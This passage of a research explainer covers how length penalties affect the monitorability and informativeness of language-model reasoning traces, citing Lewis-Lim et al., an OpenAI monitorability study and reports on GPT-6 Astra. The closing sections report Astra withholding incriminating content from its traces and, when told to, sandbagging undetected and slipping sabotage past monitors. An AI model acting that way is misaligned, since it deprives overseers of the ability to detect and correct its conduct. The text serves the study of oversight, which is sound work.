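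Lewis-Lim and colleagues also did not compare their models with ones trained only for correctness. Another useful comparison is to delete random sentences from the original traces until they are as short as the new ones. If a monitor does equally badly on the cut traces and the new ones, the loss comes from having less text. If it does worse on the new traces, the model has dropped a disproportionate share of the informative parts.

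### Predicting the model's other answers

A trace can also help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by giving other language models a question and its answer, with or without the trace, and asking them to predict the answer to a related question. They measured the gain as

(accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) / (1 − accuracy without trace)

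If the trace raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, it adds 9 of the 30 percentage points still available, or 30% of the possible improvement. Lewis-Lim and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it differs from the hint test because a trace can help predict later answers well without mentioning everything that influenced the model.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting, mainly because the models answered less consistently. If a model picks an option only 60% of the time, an observer cannot correctly predict that choice more than 60% of the time from any trace. Changes in the gain correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and at 0.46 with changes in trace length. On Qwen3-8B, the group-relative penalty shortened traces by 65%, but the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

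Olmo3-7B's diabetes predictions show how a trace can become less useful while keeping its main point. Before training, the model answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it cited glucose in its traces as the deciding factor. With an L1 target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes for only 91% of patients in the diabetic range, about half of those in the prediabetic range and a quarter of those with normal glucose. It still presented prediabetic glucose in its traces as the main risk factor, but the gain from reading them dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%.

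Traces became less informative in some settings when the related question had a different answer from the first. The original traces already misled the predictors slightly on these questions, and training lowered the predictors' accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. For example, a trace that dismisses a minor risk factor is a poor guide to a patient for whom that factor changes the answer.

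### GPT-6 Astra

The controlled experiments use models of up to 8 billion parameters. For frontier models, outsiders depend mainly on developers' reports. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) list length penalties among several reasons to expect monitorability to decline. They followed training runs for o3 and GPT-5.1 and found little decline on average. But on some tasks, such as science questions with a planted hint, traces became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

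OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

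The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which reports significantly lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths". Shorter output alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and OpenAI does not name length pressure as a cause.
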